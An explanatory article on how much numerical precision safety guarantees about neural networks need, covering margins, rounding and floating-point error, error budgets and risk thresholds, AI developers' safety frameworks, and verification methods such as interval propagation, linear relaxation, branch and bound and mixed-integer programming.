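# How much numerical precision do safety guarantees about neural networks need?

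## What a numerical safety guarantee says and which errors it can contain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. The network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image or an encoded sentence, and returns other numbers, which determine what road sign a car recognises or what word a chatbot writes next. No programmer wrote the rules, so nobody can tell from the code how the network will behave on a new input. People who rely on it therefore ask for a guarantee, which usually depends on a number.

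*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for high-assurance AI, lists three things needed to support that number: a specification of acceptable behaviour, a model of the world in which the system acts, and a verifier, the procedure that produces the guarantee. For a single network, the specification is often simple. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write it as an implication: if the input lies in a permitted set, then the output lies in an acceptable set.

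### Three forms of claim

The strictest claims cover every input in a set. Suppose a network sorts photographs of road signs, and for one photograph of a stop sign its output is 4.1 for "stop", 3.2 for "yield" and lower for every other sign. The margin is the smallest gap between the correct class and any competing class, here 0.9. A guarantee might be that the margin stays positive for every image that differs from this photograph by at most 0.01 in each pixel. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin this way and counts the network as robust at the photograph only if the minimum margin over the whole permitted set is above zero. A single permitted image with a negative margin is a counterexample. There are too many permitted images to try one by one, so proving the guarantee requires computing a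 bound on the minimum.

A safety claim about every possible prompt is usually hopeless for a chatbot, since some prompt will produce a bad answer. A more useful claim is that failures occur with probability at most *p*. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for stating such claims, gives the example of a model that must respond safely with probability at least 0.99 to prompts from a distribution designed to elicit harm, which means a failure rate of at most 0.01. To check this, a tester draws independent prompts from the distribution, counts the acceptable answers, and converts the count into a range that contains the true probability with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The claim is meaningful only for a specified distribution, because the same chatbot can have a failure rate of 0.01 on hostile prompts and 0.00001 on recipe requests.

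Claims about explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts that people can understand. Researchers identify a set of components, called a circuit, and claim that it accounts for a share *s* of the network's behaviour. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and still answers 81% correctly after researchers replace everything outside the circuit with constants. By that measure, the circuit accounts for 81/90, or 0.9, of the model's accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a stricter condition, requiring the circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, because a circuit can match the network at every sampled point and still differ from it after a small change in the input.

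### Where the errors come from

*Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) lists the errors that numerical analysts have long recognized in scientific simulation: the equations simplify reality, the computer replaces continuous quantities with a grid, the algorithm stops early or approximates, and the hardware rounds. Carson adds that researchers almost always study these errors in isolation and frequently ignore rounding altogether. Guarantees about neural networks contain errors similar to most of these, and a few of their own.

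Rounding error arises because a computer keeps only a fixed number of digits. It enters all three forms of claim because each depends on running the network or computing with its weights.

Relaxation error arises when a verifier replaces a complicated function with a simpler bound on it. Most networks contain a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *s* can be anything from −2 to 2, the difference ReLU(*s* + 1) − ReLU(*s*) always lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that treats the two terms separately computes a range of 0 to 3 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second, so its lower bound on the difference is −2. Reaching that bound would require *s* to be −2 in the first term and 2 in the second, which is impossible. If a network's margin is 0.5 plus this difference, the margin is always at least 0.5, but the verifier can only prove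 that it is at least −1.5. Troxell and colleagues build test networks that exploit this weakness.

The guarantee of −1.5 is still true because it comes from an outer relaxation, which adds possibilities without removing any. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher than the minimum over the original set inside it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses outer relaxations for its certificates.

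Sampling error comes from testing a finite number of inputs. A chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts will get through 100 random prompts without a failure about 37% of the time.

Truncation error comes from cutting a calculation short, for instance by dropping the small terms of a long sum. Modelling error comes from replacing the real thing with a simplified description, such as an explanation of a network or the world model used to prove that a robot will not hit anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calculates how much modelling error can weaken a safety proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a behaviour proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this bound is about 0.905, and a more exact proof would not raise it.

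The last error on the list is a mismatch between the inputs used in testing and the inputs the network later receives. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. The bound holds as long as the other model's weights, its system prompt (its standing instructions), its method of choosing words and the distribution of users' prompts stay the same. A change that alters the distribution of prompts and answers requires computing the bound again. More digits or more samples from the old distribution can't fix the mismatch, which makes it easy to overlook in an otherwise precise guarantee.

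These errors also combine. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns explanations of small networks into proofs about their accuracy. It reports that when nobody knows how the unexplained remainders of several components interact, a proof has to assume the worst interaction. The worst-case error can then grow quickly from component to component, even where the measured remainders are small.

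### Size and direction

The absolute error of a number is its distance from the true value, and the relative error is that distance divided by the true value. The absolute error is the natural measure for a margin because the verifier compares the margin with zero, and an error smaller than 0.9 cannot change the sign of a margin of 0.9. For small probabilities, the relative error is the right measure. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the estimate is three in a million, the absolute error is only 0.000002, but the relative error is 200%, and an operator who relies on the estimate will plan for three times the expected number of accidents. If the two rates were swapped, the operator would plan for only a third of the expected number.

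The direction of an error matters more than its size. A one-sided bound can be wrong in only one direction, while an estimate can fall on either side of the truth. The useful bound is a lower one for a margin or for the share of behaviour explained, and an upper one for a failure rate. Suppose a network's true minimum margin is −0.1 and an estimate puts it at 0.1. The estimate is off by only 0.2, far less than the error of 2 in the ReLU example, but relying on it would mean approving an unsafe network, which the crude bound of −1.5 would not have allowed. Proving a limit on an estimate's error turns the estimate into a bound. For example, an estimate of 0.1 with a proven error of at most 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.05.

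A loose bound can prevent safe networks from being approved. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents with several layers of safeguards. Pessimistic assumptions about how the layers fail together can leave a valid bound too weak to show that a system meets its safety target, even when it does.

Verification researchers call these properties soundness and completeness. A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property being checked holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever that property holds. Complete verifiers may take a long time. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches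 for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but it is not sound, because the search may have missed one.

A certificate is a verifier's statement that a property holds for every input in a given set. Lamb and colleagues also use the word for a bound on an average error rate. A bound is vacuous if it is true but too loose to certify anything. Gross and colleagues note that an empty proof is enough to establish a vacuous bound, such as that every network has an accuracy of at least zero. The margin bound of −1.5 is also vacuous, although obtaining it required computation.

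### Floating-point numbers

All these numbers are calculated with computer arithmetic, which has its own errors. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, 6.02 is the significand and 23 is the exponent. A floating-point number has a significand with a fixed count of binary digits (bits) and an exponent that scales it by a power of two. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy format with three significand bits, in which the only numbers from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and the only numbers from 4 up to 8 are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so relative precision stays roughly constant while absolute precision gets worse as numbers grow.

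When the exact result of an addition or multiplication falls between two such numbers, the hardware normally returns the nearer one. The unit roundoff, *u*, is the largest relative error this can cause in one operation. It equals 2 to the power −*p*, where *p* is the number of significand bits, provided the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. Four formats matter for neural networks:

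| Format | Total bits | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 (double precision) | 64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 (single precision) | 32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 (half precision) | 16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Float32 is the usual default in machine-learning software, according to Manino and colleagues. Of the two 16-bit formats, float16 is more precise but overflows above about 65,000, while bfloat16 keeps the range of float32 but has the equivalent of only about three decimal digits of precision, according to *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020). Short formats are attractive because they are fast. In Carson's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, both 16-bit formats run about thirty times as fast as float64.

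Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and Carson warns that standard error bounds often hold only while *n* times *u* is below 1, where *n* is the size of the problem. This allows *n* to reach nearly 17 million in float32 but only 255 in bfloat16. Such bounds assume that every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction. Probabilistic analyses can often replace *n* with its square root, but the guarantee is then no longer certain.

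Szász and colleagues illustrate rounding error with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose exact value is 1. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upward, float32 can represent only even integers. The sum 16,777,217 lies halfway between two of them, so the tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 16,777,216, and the subtraction leaves 0. Float64 can represent 16,777,217, so it returns 1. Floating-point addition is also not associative, so the order of the additions can change the result. Float32 returns 1 if it computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adds 1.

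The only rounding in that sum had a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the subtraction was exact. The answer was still wrong by 100%, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves the error. Computing a margin involves the same kind of subtraction. If two outputs are 100.02 and 100.01, and each has a relative error of up to 0.01%, the computed margin can be anywhere between about −0.01 and 0.03.

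Rounding to the nearest floating-point number produces an error whose direction is unknown. The floating-point standard also provides directed rounding, which always rounds down or always rounds up. A verifier can use it to compute a lower and an upper bound at each step of a calculation. The rounding error in each operation can be up to twice as large as with rounding to nearest, but the exact value lies between the final two bounds.

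Even a correct bound on the exact value may not hold for the deployed network, the one people use. The exact value is the output of the real-arithmetic network, which computes without rounding, whereas the deployed network rounds. Rounding can change a function's properties as well as its last digits. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which never decreases in real arithmetic. In float32 it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but 0.93749994 for an input very slightly above 15. The deployed network may also have several possible outputs for the same input, because hardware that splits a long sum among parallel processors can add the pieces in a different order from one run to the next. A certificate for the real-arithmetic network can be a false certificate for some of those outputs.

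## Setting the error tolerance from the decision it must support

No error is too large in itself. A rounding error of 0.001 does no harm to a margin of 0.9, but it can produce a false certificate if the margin is 0.0005. What counts is the tolerance, the largest error in a number that leaves the decision based on it unchanged. An engineer can find it in four steps:

1. State the decision, such as whether to release a chatbot.
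2. State the threshold, the value of the number at which the decision changes.
3. Measure the distance from the number to the threshold.
4. Divide that distance among the sources of error, so that all of them together cannot cross the threshold.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe, gives airliner manufacturers similar advice. A manufacturer that cannot validate critical data should either add conservatism or study the uncertainty closely enough to show that it does not affect the conclusion. Precision beyond that would not change the decision.

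### Slack in a margin

Suppose a road-sign classifier has a margin of 0.60 on a photograph of a stop sign, and a verifier proves that no permitted change to the image can lower the margin by more than 0.55. The decision is whether to issue a certificate, and the threshold is a margin of zero. The slack is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.

If rounding can change a certified margin of 0.05 by at most 0.00001, a more precise number format would not change the decision. If rounding can change the margin by 0.1, the deployed network's margin could fall to −0.05, and the certificate could be false. A verifier can guard against this by subtracting a bound on the rounding error from the margin before it issues the certificate.

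The margin depends on two outputs, and their errors can add up. If each output can be wrong by 0.03, the margin can be wrong by 0.06, which is more than the slack of 0.05. The slack must also cover everything else the verifier left out. If an engineer stores the weights in a shorter format after verification, and this can change the margin by 0.04, only 0.01 remains for rounding.

The largest term usually deserves attention first. Here 0.55 is only an upper limit, and the largest possible change might be 0.40. Proving that would raise the slack to 0.20, whereas eliminating a rounding error of 0.00001 would barely change it.

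### Thresholds from deployment volume

The acceptable failure rate often depends on how many times the system is used. A chatbot that answers one billion queries a day answers 365 billion a year. If its operator wants fewer than one expected failure a year, the rate must be below 1 in 365 billion, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per query. A rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day.

The wording of the decision can matter more than the precision of the measurement. If the failure rate is exactly 2.7 × 10⁻¹² and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure during the year is 63%. An operator who wants a 99% chance of no failures that year needs a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is about a hundred times lower.

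Ordinary testing cannot establish either figure. If *n* runs produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so even the easier target requires 1.1 trillion error-free runs, or three years of the chatbot's entire traffic. In a hospital that sends it 1,000 queries a day, the same model could meet the same yearly goal with an error rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A guarantee based on volume therefore has to state the volume, since growth in traffic can push the expected number of errors above the goal without any change to the model.

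### An error budget

A test rarely measures the rate that matters. Suppose an operator will accept at most one failure per million uses. The automatic grader that checks the test answers misses 20% of failures, and conditions in real use may make failures ten times likelier than in the test. The operator can work backward from the target:

- A rate of 10⁻⁶ in real use corresponds to a rate of 10⁻⁷ in the test.
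- The grader catches only 80% of those failures, so the rate it reports must be below 8 × 10⁻⁸.

Showing this takes about 37 million runs in which the grader finds no failure. Three million would be enough if the grader were perfect and the test perfectly realistic. Evidence that failures are at most five times as likely in real use as in the test would halve the 37 million, while a perfect grader alone would reduce it only to 30 million.

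That factor for real use is often the hardest number to justify. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simple case where a tester can calculate it. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% with the numbers reversed. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on German pets is 90.7%. The error rate is therefore 9.3%, about 1.5 times the 6% measured in the cat-heavy test. The error rate cannot exceed 15% for any mixture of cats and dogs, so a factor of 2.5 would cover them all. A tester cannot calculate the factor this way for a chatbot whose users may send kinds of prompts that nobody tested. The factor of ten is then a judgement, and whoever issues the guarantee should describe it as one.

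### Adding, multiplying and the union bound

Errors in a sum or difference add up in the worst case, so the total change to a margin from all sources must fit within the same slack. Corrections to a rate multiply, so in the budget above, dividing by 0.8 and multiplying by 10 makes the true rate up to 12.5 times the reported one. The factor of ten has to cover the failures the grader misses as well as those it catches, and a tester who estimated that factor with the same grader would have no evidence about the missed ones.

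Multiplication is riskier when it combines safeguards. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful answers, both miss one answer in 10,000 when their misses are independent, but one in 100 when they miss the same answers. To get the correct combined rate, multiply the first filter's miss rate by the second filter's miss rate on the answers that got past the first. If that second rate is 30%, the combined rate is 0.3%, thirty times the figure that assumes independence. The FAA tells manufacturers to check for such dependence whenever they combine the probability of a system failure with that of an outside condition, such as bad weather. The same care applies to AI developers that rely on several layers of protection, as OpenAI does with the sandboxes, blocking and monitoring it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

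If a system has several failure modes, the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, however the failures depend on each other. This is called the union bound. For 100 failure modes with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, the bound is 10⁻⁷. This can overstate the risk, because the actual probability would be only 10⁻⁹ if all the failures always occurred together.

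*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) divides a risk budget for a car's automatic emergency brake among failure modes, weighting each by how often the car meets the conditions for it. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, with glare present 10% of the time, a scratched lens 1% of the time and sensor noise always. If each failure mode gets an equal share of the budget, the failure rate may be 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour during glare, 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise. The weights are estimates, and if lenses turn out to be scratched 10% of the time, failures from that cause alone could be more than three times the total limit.

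The union bound also applies to confidence. If the test result, the grader's miss rate and the factor for real use each come with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%, which leaves only 85% confidence in the conclusion. To keep 95% overall, the operator can allow each a third of the 5% chance of error. The test then needs about 51 million clean runs instead of 37 million.

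### Who may set the threshold

All of these calculations depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. In Levy and Perl's approach, a competent authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and certify the system only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

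Levy and Perl argue that the limit is a judgement about what people ought to accept, which no engineering calculation can supply. They compare it to a speed limit. A driver who obeys the speed limit can still kill someone, but society tolerates some accidents in exchange for mobility. They want the authority to publish the limit before testing begins. This also prevents developers from looking at the results first and then choosing a limit they pass.

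*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) likewise assigns the choice to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes. Until they act, it recommends that developers consult the public and state their own limits, because a developer that chooses safeguards without stating a limit still accepts some risk, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Where severity is hard to quantify, the framework suggests describing the harm in words and giving its probability as a number, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

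An authority can also set more than one threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. For risks in between, the general principle is that operators reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. If the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the true risk could be nearly five times higher or nearly twenty times lower without changing the decision.

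### The aviation figure and its scope

The precedent that Levy and Perl use is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which they adopt for the emergency brake. The FAA's guidance for large passenger aircraft contains this figure as the strictest of several limits on failure conditions:

| Severity | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
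|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | about 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so the total for the whole aircraft can be higher. A calculated probability up to three times the limit can still comply, because data on component failures is rarely precise enough to justify an exact cutoff.

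The figure came from an error budget built on three round numbers. According to the FAA's history, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of such accidents, which gave those systems a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Checking the combined probability of every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

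The FAA does not consider meeting the number enough if experience shows that the failure can occur, and it does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe. It also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it recommends controlling design mistakes through development assurance. This is a systematic process of setting and checking requirements, and it is stricter when the possible consequences are worse.

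A neural network's errors are more like design mistakes than worn-out parts, because every copy tends to fail on the same inputs. The aviation precedent therefore supports having an authority state a limit, but gives little support for trying to measure a network's failure rate down to 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples is likely to stray from its expected value. At 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. They present the brake as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a deployed system.

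The Concorde budget needed a rough count of the ways to fail. General-purpose AI systems have an unknown number of failure conditions and keep changing, so dividing 10⁻⁷ among those conditions is also hard. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers build aircraft to precise specifications and can search the designs systematically for hazards, while developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model since the safety assessment.

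Levy and Perl exclude deliberate misuse from their method, which treats failures as random. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon does not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion defeats the safeguards and somebody posts it online, the failure rate in use can rise by many orders of magnitude even though the model hasn't changed. The query is also an awkward unit for setting a limit. For a chatbot with a billion queries a day, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per query allows one failure every day, and a query can be anything from a request for a recipe to an order to reconfigure a company's servers.

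Some harms are also hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exists for loss of control over an AI system, and that discrimination is difficult to express as a risk estimate. They warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. These are good reasons not to copy aviation's figure, but weaker reasons to state no figure at all, particularly when the use is defined, its volume is known, and testers can recognise the kind of failure in question.

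### Numbers in safety cases and developers' frameworks

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The word "acceptably" implies a threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

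AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how companies manage catastrophic risks, contain few usable numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or documented how it had set that tolerance. None specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

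Most of the numbers Stelling and colleagues found describe how severe an outcome would be. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither includes an acceptable probability, so we can't calculate a permitted failure rate from either.

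Most frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found such thresholds in nine policies. Most state them in words, though xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. OpenAI has one numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

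The standard for the safeguards that follow is often verbal too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company therefore both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising this framework. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can discover new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and write working attacks on them without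 step-by-step human direction. This definition sets no limit on how often the safeguards may fail.

European rules require something closer to an error budget. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include a safety margin when they apply their thresholds. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users circumvent. Developers' frameworks often omit this margin. The code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", and a margin expressed in words is hard to divide among sources of error.

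The four steps work when the capability threshold is a number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a developer must tighten its security once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The framework acknowledges that tying such a score to a level of risk remains difficult, but the tolerable error in the score itself can be measured. Suppose a model solves 55% of a random sample of 200 similar tasks. At 95% confidence, the sampling error alone is about 5.8 percentage points, which is more than the 5-point distance to the threshold, so the developer should tighten security or test more. With 1,000 tasks, the sampling error would fall to about 2.6 points, leaving 2.4 points to cover any improvement that better prompts and tools might bring.

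## Bounding a network's outputs: how much computation a tighter bound costs

In the road-sign example, a tighter bound could have raised the slack from 0.05 to 0.20. Precision takes computing time, though, and for some networks it takes more than anyone can afford. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* from −1 to 1

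The property to prove is that *y* stays below 1.5. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so one of the two terms is always zero and the other is the absolute value of *x*. The maximum of *y* is therefore 1, and the property is true. Nobody can reason this way about thousands of ReLUs, so a verifier needs a mechanical procedure. The calculations below use exact arithmetic, although real verifiers also round.

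### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, one layer at a time:

1. *x* lies in [−1, 1], so −*x* also lies in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU replaces negative limits with zero, so ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) both lie in [0, 1].
3. Adding the lower limits and the upper limits puts *y* in [0, 2].

The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too high because step 3 treats the two terms separately, although both depend on the same *x*. However, the whole calculation takes only about twice as much computation as running the network.

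### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of *x* by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the line joining its two ends never passes below it:

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

ReLU(*z*) is at least 0 and at least *z*. The three lines form a triangle around the graph. If *l* and *u* have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the interval and needs no approximation.

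In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1 for both ReLUs, so ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (−*x* + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and leaves *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Linear relaxation doesn't always work this well. The margin 0.5 + ReLU(*s* + 1) − ReLU(*s*) from the first section, with *s* from −2 to 2, has a true minimum of 0.5, and intervals give a lower bound of −1.5. At *s* = −1, both ReLUs are zero, but the upper line in the relaxation lets ReLU(*s*) be as large as 0.5. Linear relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0, which is much better than −1.5 but not positive, so the verifier can't issue a certificate.

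### Branch and bound

A verifier that can't prove a property over the whole input set can divide the set and bound each part separately. In the first example, it can split the inputs at zero. For *x* from 0 to 1, −*x* is never positive, so ReLU(−*x*) is exactly 0 and *y* is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for *x* from −1 to 0. Interval bounds, which failed on the whole set, therefore prove the property after one split.

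The margin example needs both a split at *s* = 0 and linear bounds. If *s* is at least 0, the interval bounds are [1, 3] for ReLU(*s* + 1) and [0, 2] for ReLU(*s*), so the difference could still be −1. Both ReLUs are linear here, so linear bounds give the exact difference, (*s* + 1) − *s* = 1. If *s* is at most 0, ReLU(*s*) is 0 and the difference cannot be negative. The verifier therefore obtains the exact minimum margin of 0.5.

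On a larger network, the verifier drops each part as soon as its bound satisfies the property, and splits the remaining parts again. It can split on the network's inputs or on whether a particular ReLU's input is positive. In the worst case, splitting on each uncertain ReLU doubles the number of parts, so 30 uncertain ReLUs can produce about a billion. Much of the progress in verification comes from discarding parts sooner. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a new pruning method in the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, that can cut the running time by more than half on proofs that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

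### Exact solving by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For each ReLU whose input can have either sign, the verifier adds a switch *a* that must be 0 or 1. It then describes the output *r* with four constraints:

- *r* ≥ 0
- *r* ≥ *z*
- *r* ≤ *u* × *a*
- *r* ≤ *z* − *l* × (1 − *a*)

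When *a* is 1, the second and fourth constraints force *r* to equal *z*. When *a* is 0, the first and third force *r* to be 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The example has two switches, and so four settings. With only the first switch on, *y* equals *x*, and with only the second on, *y* equals −*x*, so the maximum is 1 in both cases. The switches can be both on or both off only at *x* = 0, where *y* is 0. The solver returns a maximum of exactly 1, along with an input that reaches it.

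If the switches could take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints would reduce to the triangle of the linear relaxation. To avoid trying every setting, solvers first solve this relaxed problem and then fix switches one at a time, which is again branch and bound. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

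### How looseness grows with depth and width

Interval errors can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns *p* and *q* into *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, and the next recovers *p* and *q* by taking half the sum and half the difference. If *p* and *q* both start in [−1, 1], the interval for each output is [−2, 2] after the first layer and still [−2, 2] after the second, which is twice as wide as it should be. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid this error because they express every layer in terms of *p* and *q*.

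Linear bounds lose precision at the ReLUs. The line that bounds a ReLU from above is 0.5 too high at zero when the input lies in [−1, 1], and 1 too high when it lies in [−2, 2]. A loose bound in one layer therefore increases this error in the next layer and leaves more ReLUs whose input has an uncertain sign.

In a wide layer, the errors add up. If a unit sums 100 copies of the example, each with its own input, the true maximum is 100 and the interval bound is 200. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses a similar effect in methods that bound one operation at a time. For the curved parts of a function, these methods sum the worst cases of all the operations, even if no single input produces them all at once.

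Some of this looseness is unavoidable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) cites a proof that no choice of networks makes interval analysis exact for all convex piecewise-linear functions. The triangle relaxation can be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, including the example *y*. For nonconvex functions, a verifier may have to bound several ReLUs jointly. In the margin example, it could add the constraint ReLU(*s* + 1) ≥ ReLU(*s*), which gives the correct minimum of 0.5.

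*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even relaxations that bound several neurons jointly cannot be exact for every ReLU network as it stands. They become exact if the verifier splits the input set suitably or adds specially designed ReLUs to the network.

### Why no known method is always fast

Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that the search for a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding the right combination of on and off states is the hard part, since 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations.

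The search is also NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One way to see this is to turn a logic puzzle into a network, as one benchmark (a set of test problems) in the 2026 competition does. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the puzzle, and another turns positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier has solved the puzzle if it finds inputs that make the first output 1 without making the second positive.

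A problem that is in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Proving that there is no counterexample is the complement of deciding whether one exists, and is just as hard in general.

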